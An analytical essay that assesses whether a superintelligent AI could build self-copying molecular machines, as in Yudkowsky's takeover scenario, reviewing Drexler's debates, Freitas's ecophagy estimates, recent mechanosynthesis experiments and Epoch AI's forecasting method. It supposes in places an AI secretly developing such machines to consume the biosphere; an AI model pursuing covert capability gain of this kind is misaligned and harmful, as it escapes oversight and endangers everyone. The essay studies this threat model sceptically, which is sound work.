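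Smalley was wrong about that last point, since a person can lack a plan for something without thinking it impossible. His claim about water was also too strong. The protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis works in a region with an extremely strong electric field. The National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, later said this region was not an ordinary watery environment.

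The objection that only a short list of reactions would work was much better than the one about fingers. It came in the last letter of the exchange, so Drexler did not answer it there. No general principle of physics determines how long the list is, so chemists have to find out by trying reactions.

In his letters, Drexler defended a desktop factory with supplies, computers and moving parts inside it, and he said explicitly that it would involve no swarms of roaming nanobots. The machines in Yudkowsky's 2022 AI scenario do roam, and they have to collect carbon from the air, keep out oxygen and water, and copy themselves without a factory around them. A good argument for Drexler's factory therefore at best partly supports the feasibility of these machines.

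### Can a dry machine live outdoors?

A critic who writes online about chemistry took up Smalley's question in 2023 and applied it to free-living machines. The critic argues that a catalyst has to flex to hold its target and to drive one reaction with energy from another, and that anything that flexible shakes violently at room temperature. Bolting it to a stiff arm doesn't help, because the tip still shakes. The critic also argues that small parts inside the machine would clump together without liquid between them, and that a machine with a vacuum inside would have to pump out the gas that leaked in with every delivery.

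Diamond is also hard to build with, because the fragments needed to extend its surface at room temperature are so reactive that they would attack the machinery that made them. The critic also knows of no way to remove carbon atoms from diamond at low temperature, so it is unclear how a machine with a diamond shell would open up to copy itself. If the machine needs enzymes after all, it also needs ribosomes to make them, and the critic asks what the arms would then be for.

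One commenter asked about the diamond-building tips that chemists have simulated on computers, which do not look like enzymes. The critic answered that the objection already included these tips' need for a high vacuum and very reactive ingredients. Another commenter said that the critic kept solving one problem in the obvious way and then finding a problem with that solution, when a designer could change several things at once. For example, a machine could send power through a sealed wall mechanically or electrically instead of carrying fuel molecules across it. The same commenter suggested using biology to do the copying and dry machines to make valuable products, such as computers.

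Many of the critic's points are about whether the machine could compete with ordinary life. For example, the critic uses "too much energy" to mean too much for it to compete. That is a fair standard for grey goo, but a slow and wasteful assembler could still supply an AI with computers if the AI could shelter and feed it. The critic also argued that if a mind only slightly smarter than the best humans could invent these machines, an expert should be able to see roughly how. That argument is weak because physicists in 1930 could not have seen roughly how to build a nuclear weapon.

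The problems of leaks, clumping and the sealed shell remain, and nobody in the exchange produced a complete design that avoids them all. An assessor should therefore keep separate records for a sealed factory and a free-living machine. Known physics gives no clear reason to think the factory is impossible. The same is true of wet free-living machines, which already exist, but dry ones face a list of unsolved physical problems.

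### What the National Research Council concluded

In his letters, Drexler asked for an independent scientific review. A US law dated two days after the magazine's issue called for a similar study, on whether molecular self-assembly could work as a manufacturing method. The findings are in the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of its review *A Matter of Size*.

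Self-assembly means that molecules drift, stick together and settle into a pattern without anyone placing them, as water molecules do when water freezes. The committee concluded that this was clearly feasible for materials and simple devices, because factories already used it. It then went beyond its instructions and considered systems that could build complex things with molecular precision.

According to the chapter, simple self-assembly has no way to correct mistakes, so the chance of a critical one grows with the number of parts. The same is true of an arm without error correction. Freitas estimates that the smallest self-copying assembler would need about 70 million atoms. If the arm placed them one at a time and misplaced one in a million, the average copy would contain 70 mistakes, and practically none would be perfect. For half the copies to be perfect, the arm could misplace only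 about one atom in a hundred million. Drexler's answer is redundancy, or spare parts that keep the machine working despite some faults, but these add atoms to place.

The committee accepted that Drexler's arguments used established science and did not call his machines impossible, but it found the arguments hard to evaluate because many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated experimentally. It concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speeds and efficiencies such systems could achieve "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended funding researchers who could produce demonstrations.

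This verdict is awkward for exploratory engineering, because exploratory engineers assume cautious values for these same uncertain quantities and then calculate with them. If nobody knows what error rate is attainable, an engineer can't tell which assumed rate would be cautious.

### How fast could a replicator grow?

Suppose a free-living assembler works, weighs 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms and copies itself every hour, as in the earlier example. How long would it take to become 10¹⁵ kilograms of assemblers, which is about Freitas's estimate of the mass of carbon in all living things?

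The mass has to grow by a factor of 10³⁰. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, or roughly 10³, so a hundred doublings are enough. At an hour each, they take 100 hours, a little over four days.

The machines also need energy. Freitas reports Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of carbon-rich product would typically use up about 100 megajoules, or 10⁸ joules, with methods that do not aim for efficiency. So 10¹⁵ kilograms would take 10²³ joules. Freitas puts the sunlight reaching a cloudless Earth at about 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. Rounding this down to 10¹⁷ to allow for clouds gives

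10²³ joules ÷ 10¹⁷ watts = 10⁶ seconds

or about 12 days, even if the machines capture every ray. Without the rounding it is just under seven.

The two limits apply at different stages. At first the machines have plenty of sunlight, so their population doubles every hour. After about 92 hours it weighs 3.6 × 10¹² kilograms, and doubling again within the hour would take all the available sunlight. From then on the machines can add only 10⁹ kilograms a second. The last eight doublings, which would have taken eight hours with enough sunlight, take eleven and a half days, and the whole process takes about fifteen days.

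Faster copying hardly changes this. If the machines doubled every 1,000 seconds, which is Drexler's figure for a factory making its own weight, the total would still be nearly thirteen days. Efficiency matters much more. Machines that turned a tenth of the sunlight into useful energy would need about four months, or more than three years if they also covered only a tenth of the planet.

Spreading out also takes time. Machines drifting from a single starting point on a wind of ten metres a second would need about three weeks to reach the far side of the world. That is longer than the fifteen-day figure, so meeting it would require many starting points or faster transport.

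The assessor can be fairly confident about the sunlight, because greater intelligence would not make the Sun brighter. But the 12-day limit also depends on the figure of 100 megajoules, which is only an estimate for machines that nobody has built. Drexler thinks the figure could in principle be as low as 0.1 megajoules. The energy limit would then fall from 12 days to 17 minutes, and the hourly doubling would become the bottleneck.

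### When a bound is not a bound

Freitas wrote his paper on global ecophagy, the consumption of the whole biosphere, to find out how quickly grey goo could cause it and whether anyone would notice in time. Machines that eat living things can burn their food instead of waiting for sunlight, but they have to get rid of the heat. Freitas calculated that, at 100 megajoules a kilogram, machines that consumed the biosphere slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need about 20 months. If they let the average temperature reach 27°C, the last seventeen or so doublings would take seven months. He concluded that careful monitoring would catch every scenario he examined early enough for a defence.

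Hal Finney, a computer scientist, found the numbers useful but not reassuring. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, pointed out that the 20 months apply only to goo designed to avoid notice, and people would surely notice the biosphere disappearing. He also disputed the 100-megajoule figure, which Drexler gave for machines whose designers did not care much about wasted energy. Efficiency would matter a great deal for goo that had to hide its heat. By Freitas's figures, plants use about 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. At 10 megajoules, the seven months become about three weeks.

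The number was cautious when Drexler used it to argue that a factory could work, because a factory that works despite wasting energy makes his case stronger. Freitas used the same number to argue that a disaster would be slow, and for that purpose a wasteful machine is the optimistic assumption.

Yudkowsky and Soares's figure of less than three days for consuming the biosphere comes from Freitas's calculation for airborne machines that would live on sunlight and the gases in the air. But Freitas's result of two days is only the time the machines would need to block out the Sun. Using up the carbon in the air would take them another 72 days, and he treats the eating of living things separately.

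Freitas's copying time of two days is for an airborne machine wrapped in graphite to keep out ultraviolet light. He added this shield because he followed Drexler, who had conservatively assumed that a single radiation hit would disable a machine. The working part has a radius of 59 nanometres, compared with 275 for the whole machine, so the shield takes up about 99% of the volume. Copying time in his calculation is proportional to the radius, so removing the shield would cut the time to roughly half a day. Yudkowsky and Soares say the single-hit assumption was false, and that Freitas was therefore wrong to regard his result as an upper bound on the speed.

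Other assumptions in the same calculation make the machines too fast. He ignored the time they would need to spread around the world, and he assumed they could be made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, which he said would be very difficult. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares call the numbers "conservative in different directions".

Whether an assumption is cautious depends on the claim. Before trusting a bound, the assessor should write down the claim and note beside each assumption whether correcting it would strengthen or weaken the claim. If every correction would strengthen the claim, the bound holds as far as those assumptions are concerned. If some would weaken it, the assessor should treat the result as an estimate and give it a range.

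The same check works on Yudkowsky's claim that a superintelligence could do at least what his scenario describes. Choosing an old, well-studied design over a cleverer one makes this claim more cautious, but assuming that the design's chemistry works does not, because correcting that assumption could only weaken the claim.

### What a "yes" from physics proves

Even if the assessor decides that physics allows some kind of assembler, it doesn't follow that anyone could get from today's laboratories to one. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a one-kilogram sphere of flawless diamond, which is easy to describe but much harder to make. The National Research Council makes a similar point about Drexler's structures. Computer models can show that they would be stable, but a model of a stable structure "does not tell one how to build it".

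With assemblers the gap is especially wide, because the obvious tool for building one is another assembler. The committee thought that building large, strongly bonded three-dimensional structures might be easy, but only with tools that did not yet exist. Drexler's 2003 letter proposes a way around this that starts with molecules that assemble themselves into simple machines in liquid. Chemists would use the limited control over position that these machines provide to build machines with more control, and so on until they reach the dry factory. Each stage has to work well enough to build the next, and proving that the final factory obeys physics doesn't show that the earlier stages would.

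Freitas and Merkle defend the study of such systems anyway, arguing in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that people will take longer to build something if they cannot think systematically about it beforehand. That is a good reason to fund the work, but it is not evidence of how close anyone is to building such a system.

The National Research Council placed Drexler's work in the same tradition as two other sets of calculations. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on reaching space by rocket turned out to be right, though the first satellite did not fly until 1957. The space elevator, a cable running from the ground into space, would need a carbon-nanotube composite that was still hypothetical when the committee wrote. Both rest on respectable physics, and an assessor who had only the calculations could not tell which one the molecular assembler will turn out to resemble.

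## Compare the capability with what laboratories have built

Laboratory results can distinguish between two ideas when calculations support both. Tsiolkovsky's rocket and the space elevator both looked sound on paper, but the American engineer Robert Goddard flew a small liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926, three decades before the first satellite, while nobody has yet made a cable strong enough for the elevator. To use these results, the assessor lists the steps between what people can already do and the imagined device, and marks the ones that somebody has completed.

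A step should count as demonstrated only if the result holds under the conditions the next step needs. Good welding in a dry workshop, for instance, doesn't show that anyone can weld flood gates under water. Much of the disagreement about molecular assemblers comes from judging steps too generously or too strictly.

### The Nanofactory Collaboration's plan

Freitas and Merkle made the most serious attempt to write such a list. In 2000 they informally started the Nanofactory Collaboration, which by 2010 had grown into a loose network of 25 participants at 13 institutions. They wanted to build a factory small enough for a desk that would make diamondoid products from simple gases such as acetylene. Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* names four capabilities that this would require:

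- Mechanosynthesis on diamond, both to add atoms and to remove them.
- Programmable assembly, in which a computer directs the fitting together of finished parts.
- Massively parallel assembly, with millions of production lines working at once.
- Design software good enough to test parts and whole machines before anyone builds them.

The Collaboration projected that, with ideal funding, the first three stages of the work would be complete by 2023 and nanofactories would be on sale by 2030.

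In an interview with the Lifeboat Foundation around 2007, Freitas estimated that the effort would take 16 years and cost roughly $900 million, with most of the money coming late. The first milestone was to place carbon at a chosen spot on a diamond surface within five years, which he thought might cost only about $5 million. He expected success there to attract the rest of the money. He warned that a poorly focused effort could easily take twice as long and cost ten times as much.

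The Collaboration never received the planned funding. By its own estimate, the donated time and equipment were worth about $0.2 million a year from 2001 to 2007 and $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010. That adds up to $3.8 million over ten years, or about 0.4% of the planned budget.

### Simulating the first tool

The Collaboration began with calculations. In *Theoretical Analysis of a Carbon-Carbon Dimer Placement Tool for Diamond Mechanosynthesis*, Merkle and Freitas proposed a tool that would carry a pair of carbon atoms, called a dimer. The tool was a small diamond-like cage in which heavier atoms, such as germanium or silicon, replaced two of the corner carbons. These heavier atoms would hold the dimer loosely enough to release it.

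In 2004 the second study in the series simulated the whole placement. The energy fell by about 3 electronvolts when the dimer bonded to the diamond, so this step would happen readily. (One electronvolt is about forty times the typical energy of heat motion at room temperature.) Withdrawing the tool then took about 5 electronvolts, which an arm could supply by pulling. But pulling does not determine which bonds break, and lifting the dimer off again took less energy than leaving it behind. Four of the five simulated placements failed with germanium, and all of them failed with silicon.

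The study also found that two tools touching face to face would fuse, and that a tool touching another's side would tear off hydrogen atoms and spoil its own cargo. This matters little to someone using one tool in a vacuum, but a factory would need millions of them close together.

Two years later the team repeated the work with a more detailed method and a 200-atom piece of diamond. According to the Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200 atom surface*, this took more than 100,000 hours of processor time, and the germanium tool placed the dimer successfully both at room temperature and at 80 K (−193 °C). The same tool had mostly failed in the earlier simulation, so the result depends heavily on how the calculation is done. An assessor can't tell from this which simulation was right.

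In *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis* (2008), Freitas and Merkle went on to design a full set of nine tools and worked out 65 reaction sequences by which the tools could build diamond and graphene and also make and recharge each other. The work was careful but theoretical, and nobody had yet tried any of it on real diamond.

### Ten months on diamond

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, complained in a 2005 debate that "to date there has not been a single mechanosynthesis experiment," according to IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*. He pointed out that nobody had even pulled one hydrogen atom off a diamond surface, the most basic step.

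Moriarty was sceptical of Drexler's larger vision, but he had been discussing the chemistry with Freitas since January 2005 and thought the predictions worth testing. In 2008 a British research council gave him £1.53 million over five years to test them. The Nanofactory Collaboration (2008) announced that his team would include one postdoctoral researcher and four doctoral students, with microscopes reserved for the project.

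Moriarty later explained that in about ten months of work on diamond, the team got only a few poorly resolved images of the surface. Without a good image, nobody can tell whether an atom has moved. He needed an atomic force microscope, which feels a surface with a fine tip, because he wanted to drive reactions by pushing rather than with electric current. When the tip gets damaged on silicon, pressing it gently into the surface or giving it a voltage pulse restores its shape. Diamond is too hard for this, so the team had to carry the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. Good diamond surfaces were also hard to make, whereas heating silicon to about 1,200 °C and letting it cool routinely produces large flat areas.

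The team therefore switched to silicon, where it used force alone to flip pairs of surface atoms back and forth between two positions. This controlled atoms mechanically but added nothing to the surface. Moriarty still gave the same explanation for leaving diamond when asked at a 2013 meeting, as recorded in the Foresight Institute's *2013 conference video mechanical atom manipulation*.

The team never got far enough to try the proposed reactions, so these experiments did not show that the reactions fail. An assessor should mark carbon placement on diamond as untried and add the step of seeing the surface well enough to know what has happened, which a theorist could easily leave off the list. Freitas had made a similar point when he told the Lifeboat Foundation that working through the details tends to uncover "all sorts of hidden roadblocks".

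Laboratories have demonstrated some steps related to molecular assembly. In 1990 researchers at IBM dragged xenon atoms across a metal surface to spell the company's initials. Xenon barely bonds to anything, so this showed precise positioning but not control over chemical bonding. In 2003 another group moved selected silicon atoms on a silicon surface using mechanical force alone, which involved strong bonds.

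### Carbon on silicon in 2025 and 2026

Academic papers on diamond mechanosynthesis stopped in 2011. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a post by a researcher in the field, explains that many patent applications replaced them. The researcher works for CBN Nano Technologies, a sister company of the Canadian Bank Note Company, which prints money. In 2019, the banknote company secured $40 million from the Canadian government towards a five-year, $220 million project on atomically precise manufacturing, according to Henderson's *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification* (2019). The Ottawa Business Journal's *Ottawa nano-tech firm lands $40M from feds to manufacture better bills* reports that the immediate purpose was security features for banknotes and passports. Freitas and Merkle are among the co-authors of CBN Nano Technologies'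 main recent papers.

The company's method reverses the usual arrangement of a scanning tunnelling microscope, in which a sharp metal needle passes over a flat surface. Nobody knows exactly how the last few atoms of such a needle are arranged. CBN's chemists instead make identical tool molecules and stand them on flat silicon, and a chip with a small flat top moves above them. Each molecule acts as a needle that images the chip and also carries the atoms the researchers want to put there.

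The tool molecule is again a diamond-like cage with a germanium atom at one corner. It holds two carbon atoms under an iodine cap, which keeps them from reacting too soon. In a typical run of the experiments by Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, the steps were these:

1. The team used voltage pulses to clear two hydrogen atoms from a chosen spot on the hydrogen-covered chip.
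2. It removed the iodine cap, also with voltage, well away from that spot.
3. It lined up the tool with the spot and set the voltage to zero, so that only mechanical force could drive the reaction.
4. It brought the two surfaces together, each time 0.05 nanometres closer than before, and took an image after every attempt until the tool's appearance changed.
5. It moved to a fresh tool molecule to inspect the result.

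The carbon pair ended up in the intended place in 184 of 197 attempts. Cowie and colleagues arranged nine pairs in an X, and they also put a second pair on top of one already in place, making a chain of four carbon atoms. In their longest demonstration they set two such chains side by side. The four steps succeeded in 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of attempts, so the chance of completing the whole eight-atom pattern without a mistake is

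0.93 × 0.97 × 0.92 × 0.84 = 0.70

The result bears on the old argument about which bond breaks. Cowie and colleagues calculated a strength of 5.20 electronvolts for the carbon-germanium bond, which had to break, and 5.14 for the carbon-silicon bond, which had to hold. The tool almost always left the carbon behind, although these energies suggest it should have been slightly more likely to take the carbon back.

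The same tool did much worse on bare silicon. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* that it left its carbon on the surface in 107 of 197 attempts, and that it often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They used this fault to make a second tool, replacing the germanium with carbon so that the cage held its cargo more tightly, and shortening the molecule's legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 K (−269 °C) and all 100 at 77 K (−196 °C).

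Blue and colleagues call this perfect selectivity, but 163 successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 2%. "Perfect" also describes only the type of reaction, and a push sometimes dislodged a second silicon atom and left it loose on the surface. In one case the team found and removed the stray atom, which is a first example of repairing a mistake.

The company also removed single hydrogen atoms in 27 of 28 trials, according to Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an overview for readers interested in cryonics. Together, these experiments show that tools can make and break chosen strong bonds by mechanical positioning, without water or enzymes, at least on very cold silicon in a vacuum. None of the experiments used diamond. Smalley worried that a tool could not let go of what it carried, but for these reactions, tool design solved that problem.

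### Machines made of DNA and protein

The AI scenarios start with proteins in liquid, and on that route laboratories are further along in some ways but not in others. Using a technique called DNA origami, chemists can fold strands of DNA into boxes, flasks and other planned shapes, and one team has used a folded DNA device against tumours in mice. A British team built a molecular arm that picks up a ready-made molecule at one fixed position on a platform and releases it at another. Changes in the liquid's acidity drive the arm, so it does not work by pressing parts together.

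Computers have changed protein design more than any other item on the list. David Baker, a biochemist at the University of Washington, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins. The other winners, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, developed AlphaFold. By then, Baker's group had designed protein axles and rings that fit together and can sit at several angles, though nothing drives them to rotate. In 2025 the group reported enzymes designed from scratch that split a common type of chemical bond in several steps, much as some natural enzymes do.

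These results support Drexler's view that designing a protein is no longer the main obstacle, and they complete the step of making custom molecular parts. A first-stage assembler would also have to hold a reactive fragment, carry it to whatever position its instructions specify, and use it to build something tougher than protein, none of which the axles or enzymes do.

A wobbly protein arm wouldn't hold a tool any better than a computer-controlled microscope does, as one critic of the protein route has suggested. But a chemist can make trillions of protein machines in one tube, while the microscope works on one site at a time. A useful assembler needs both the microscope's precision and the protein machines' numbers.

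### Marking the steps

The table marks the dry route from today's technique to the machines in Yudkowsky's scenario, using published results up to the end of 2026.

| Step | Done? | Closest result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a chosen atom by force | Yes, on silicon | Hydrogen in 27 of 28 tries, silicon in 163 of 163 |
| Place carbon at a chosen spot | Yes, on silicon | 184 of 197 tries, at 4 K |
| Add carbon to carbon already placed | Begun | Chains of four atoms |
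| Find and repair mistakes | Begun | Removal of a stray silicon atom |
| Place carbon on diamond | No | Simulations that disagree |
| Reload a used tool | No | Calculated reactions |
| Build a solid part, such as a gear | No | A flat pattern of 18 carbon atoms |
| Assemble parts into a working arm | No | Designs on paper |
| Run many tools at once | No | One tool at a time |
| Copy the whole machine | No | Living cells, which are wet |
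| Live outdoors on air and sunlight | No | Algae, which are also wet |

The number of steps that laboratories have demonstrated is a poor measure of how close they are to an assembler, because the steps differ greatly in size and an assembler that lacks any one of them doesn't work. Wang, an early investor in the venture, estimates in *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers* that published work has demonstrated, or strongly implies, 60–70% of the early tool requirements in one of Freitas's roadmap reports. Even if the estimate is right, it covers only the early requirements, which laboratories would be expected to meet first.

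Going from placing single pairs of atoms to building a whole part would require much greater reliability. If Drexler's 3,500-atom gear were all carbon, a tool would have to place 1,750 pairs, and at the error rate that Cowie and colleagues achieved for single pairs (13 in 197), about 115 of them would go wrong. For half the gears to come out perfect, the tool could fail only about once in 2,500 placements, an error rate more than 150 times lower. Repairing mistakes would relax this requirement, but each repair is another operation that can fail.

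Speed is another problem. At a hypothetical rate of one placement a minute, a single microscope would need about 67 years to place the 70 million atoms that Freitas estimated for the smallest self-copying assembler, two at a time. Building even the first assembler would therefore require many tools working at once, unless the microscope became far faster or the first machine much simpler. It would also use up 35 million tool molecules, because each gives up its only pair of carbon atoms.

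Low temperatures also make it easier to place atoms accurately. By the spring formula, an arm strays about eight and a half times less at 4 K than at room temperature, and about half as much at 77 K. An experiment at 4 K is therefore weak evidence for the claim that Drexler's calculation was meant to support, that a stiff arm could place atoms accurately in a warm room. A factory could perhaps be kept cold, at some expense, but a machine that drifts through the air could not.

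Supplying such a machine with carbon is a separate difficulty. Freitas calculated the net energy needed to make adamantane, the smallest piece of diamond, from different gases. Making it from acetylene and hydrogen releases energy, while making it from methane takes about 170 kilocalories per mole and making it from carbon dioxide takes about 1,360. The Collaboration planned to supply its factory with convenient gases, but the machines in Yudkowsky's scenario take their carbon from the air, where nearly all of it is carbon dioxide. Plants also get their carbon this way, so it is possible, but the published experiments did not involve it.

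### What a stalled programme shows

The Collaboration missed its first milestone. The more likely the programme was to succeed if the milestone was achievable, the more strongly this failure suggests that the milestone was out of reach.

Suppose the assessor starts with an even chance that carbon placement on diamond is workable, and thinks that a programme with a few million dollars would have managed it one time in ten if so (both numbers are invented). The chance of seeing a failure is then 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 from the cases in which it is workable and 0.5 from the cases in which it isn't. After the failure, the probability that it is workable is

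0.45 / (0.45 + 0.5) = 0.47

so the assessor has hardly learned anything. If the programme had been large enough to succeed eight times in ten, the same failure would have cut the probability to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17.

The assessor should also ask why the programme was small. Funders and chemists had heard the arguments for assemblers, and most put their money and careers elsewhere, which is evidence about what informed people expected. I give it modest weight, because many of them were reacting to grey goo and Drexler's reputation as much as to the chemistry, and most had never looked at the particular reactions that Freitas and Merkle proposed.

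Secrecy is another reason for caution. A journal search in 2023 would have found almost nothing published after 2011, and one analyst reasonably concluded that the field was fairly dead and that placing even one pair of carbon atoms had proved too hard. CBN's project was then in its fourth year. There were clues outside the journals, including the patents and the government grant, and a reader told the analyst that at least two private companies were working on the problem. But patents do not show whether anyone has made an idea work. A reader of the Somewhereville post recalled reading them and wondering whether anybody had tried what they described. An assessor should therefore search grants and company records as well as papers, and date every mark.

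CBN's progress is better evidence of difficulty than the Collaboration's stall, because the company had far more money. Its planned budget, converted from Canadian dollars, was more than forty times what the Collaboration had in its first decade, and 58 people signed the paper by Blue and colleagues. Seven years after the grant, the company's largest published carbon pattern has 18 atoms. Much of that time presumably went into building microscopes and inventing the tool molecules, which won't have to be done again for the next pattern. The company also set out to make banknotes harder to forge, and it has published no attempt to build a machine that copies itself.

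## Estimate how long an advanced AI would need

An advanced AI might think thousands of times faster than CBN's chemists and run many copies of itself, but faster thinking would not cool a microscope or deliver a chemical any sooner. The time it would need to finish the remaining steps therefore depends on how much of the work is thinking rather than waiting.

### Epoch AI's procedure

Ajeya Cotra, who led grantmaking on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy in 2024, has predicted that a vast population of superhuman AIs would probably develop "truly sci-fi technologies", including molecular nanotechnology, within a year or two. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) treats forecasts like this one as two separate claims. One is that AIs would soon leave human experts far behind once they had automated AI research, which Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends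 in AI, finds quite plausible. The other is that enough such AIs could then build these technologies in a couple of years, as if a shortage of brilliant workers were the main thing holding technology back. Epoch AI thinks that almost nobody has checked this claim for particular technologies, and proposes a procedure for doing so:

1. Pick one technology and define it concretely.
2. State some assumptions about the AI, such as how many copies there are, how fast they run and what physical equipment they control.
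3. Estimate how long that AI would take to develop the technology, or what resources it would need.

For the assembler, step 1 means choosing between the sealed factory and the free-living machine. The assessor might define the factory as "a machine in a vacuum chamber that builds a working copy of itself from acetylene and electricity". In step 2, the assessor could assume an AI that can only send emails and place orders, then repeat the estimate for an AI whose owners have put it in charge of a thousand automated laboratories. The two estimates may differ by years even if the AIs are equally clever.

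Epoch AI expects some readers to object that such estimates already exist. Economists have estimated how much AI would raise growth, but a hundredfold rise in world output would not show whether nanotechnology existed. Other writers point out that fruit fly populations can double in days, which proves that physical things can multiply quickly but is weak evidence about what an AI could build. Exploratory engineering comes closest, though it usually leaves AI out of the analysis. For example, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg combined a 1980s design for a self-copying space probe with a procedure for taking planets apart, and argued that humanity could launch the colonisation of the whole reachable universe within decades.

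Other readers will say that the future is too uncertain. Epoch AI points to Tsiolkovsky's calculations, which came 41 years before a rocket reached space, and to Arthur C. Clarke, who described communications satellites about 19 years early, though it admits to having picked successes. As Epoch AI also says, showing a plausible path to a technology is easier than predicting when the technology will exist. Step 3 requires an estimate of how long the work would take, and Tsiolkovsky's equation would not have helped anyone predict the 41 years.

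The hardest objection to such an estimate is that nobody can model a superintelligence. Epoch AI suggests instead modelling a billion weaker AIs, each at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If those AIs could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion much smarter AIs surely could too, so the time estimated for the weaker AIs is an upper limit for the smarter ones.

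The billion experts set only a minimum for what a superintelligence could do. If they would fail, a superintelligence might still succeed, although people would then know which extra ability they were arguing about. The minimum also holds only if both have the same equipment. For example, a billion experts free to use every laboratory on Earth do not set a minimum for a smarter AI that has to work in secret by mail.

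### Binder's solar panels

Epoch AI could think of only one public example of its procedure, by Damon Binder, a physicist at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* (2026) examines how fast an economy run by AIs and robots could expand its energy supply.

Binder's basic quantity is the energy payback time, the time a power system takes to produce the energy that went into building it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days, and an economy that runs on such panels cannot grow faster than they recover that energy. Today's large solar installations have a payback time of about a year. But most of a panel's mass helps it survive decades outdoors, and an economy that doubles every few months can replace its panels much sooner. Binder therefore designs a system to last one year. The panel is a thin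 plastic film that robots unroll and staple to the ground, and batteries made mostly of iron ore supply power at night. Including these batteries and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, the system's payback time is about ten days.

Binder then adds delays. Factories need energy before they produce anything, materials spend time in processing and transport, and a field of panels finished at sunset has to wait for morning. With these included, the shortest possible doubling time is between about ten days and a month, even if every link in the supply chain adds twelve days. This limit comes from energy alone. Binder thinks that robots and computer chips could slow growth further, because they need longer supply chains.

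Binder sets atomically precise manufacturing aside, but remarks briefly that nanotechnology would face the same costs and still need weeks to double if it stored power overnight and sent it across the country. If it did everything locally, he cannot rule out a doubling time of several days. According to a note introducing a repost of Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, his analyses show that such fast growth is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

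Binder's numbers are useful because a reader can check most of them, such as the energy it takes to make a kilogram of aluminium. But nobody can look up how many failed experiments it would take to get from an 18-atom pattern to a machine that copies itself.

### Thinking time and laboratory time

Even without good numbers, the assessor can learn something by separating the work that thinking speeds up from the work that it does not. Let C be the years of thinking the project would take human researchers, and s the factor by which the AI speeds this up. Let E be the years of experiments and construction, and p the speed-up from doing many of them in parallel. If the two kinds of work do not overlap, the total time is

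T = C/s + E/p

Suppose C is 20 years, E is 10 years and s is 10,000 (all invented). The thinking takes 0.002 years, or about 18 hours. The project takes ten years if p = 1 and one year if p = 10. The table gives T in years for other values.

| | p = 1 | p = 10 | p = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 100 | 10.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| s = 10,000 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| s = 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Increasing an AI's thinking speed from a hundred times human speed to a million times saves about ten weeks. Doubling the laboratory work done at once, from p = 1 to p = 2, saves five years. How fast a superintelligence thinks therefore hardly matters here, unless its thinking also reduces E.

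The formula can underestimate the time needed because it allows p to grow without limit. Experiments often come in rounds, where researchers need the results of one round to design the next. If a project needs 100 week-long rounds (invented figures), it takes almost two years however many laboratories take part.

Yudkowsky's 2008 guess of about a week runs into this limit. His chapter mentions that some commercial laboratories promised to deliver custom molecules within 72 hours. At that speed, an AI that reordered as soon as each delivery arrived would receive only two in a week, so nearly everything would have to work the first time.

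In another respect the formula is too pessimistic, because laboratories can multiply while the project runs. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses data on US industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year without any new breakthrough. Suppose laboratories grow at the same rate, starting from p = 1. After t years they have done

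(2^t − 1) / 0.693

years' worth of work at the original rate, which comes to just over 10 after three years. The ten-year project takes three, provided that it can be split among many laboratories.

### The dispute over testing

The shortest estimates assume, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that a superintelligence would need little testing. In the formula, this means E is small, so the value of p would be unimportant.

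Critics reply that inventing a new kind of molecular machine takes more than one attempt. One of them, writing about Yudkowsky's scenario, conceded that experienced engineers can get some complicated things right the first time, such as a new circuit board. But the chips on the board are predictable because other people have tested them thoroughly, and molecular machinery has no such catalogue of tested parts. The critic thought that even 10,000 parallel attempts would not be enough without feedback, because nobody has collected the necessary data, just as nobody could work out high-energy physics without particle accelerators. An AI could not gather the data in secret from unrelated experiments either, since most of what it needed to learn would be specific to these machines.

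Yudkowsky again pointed to AlphaFold 2, which he thought this style of argument would have ruled out. In 2008 he had claimed only that a superintelligence could predict how specially chosen, easy proteins fold. AlphaFold 2, a much weaker program, later did this for natural proteins in general.

It is a good reply, but AlphaFold 2 relied on experiments. Its developers trained it on a public collection of well over 100,000 protein structures, which laboratories had spent about half a century measuring. The program made very good use of an E that other people had already completed. An AI designing a first stage out of protein would have this collection and much else that biologists have measured. For the later stages, made of diamond-like material, it would have data from a few hundred carbon placements on cold silicon and some simulations that disagree with each other.

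In another exchange, the founder of a company trying to build Drexler's machines sided with the critics, arguing that 10,000 geniuses with a billion years to think could not work out how many fingers someone is holding behind their back. The analogy goes too far, because a huge number of published measurements provide evidence about carbon chemistry, while nothing published provides evidence about the hidden fingers. The founder's better point was that many published results are wrong. An AI that could not repeat the experiments would have to guess which papers to trust, and many theories might fit the ones it picked.

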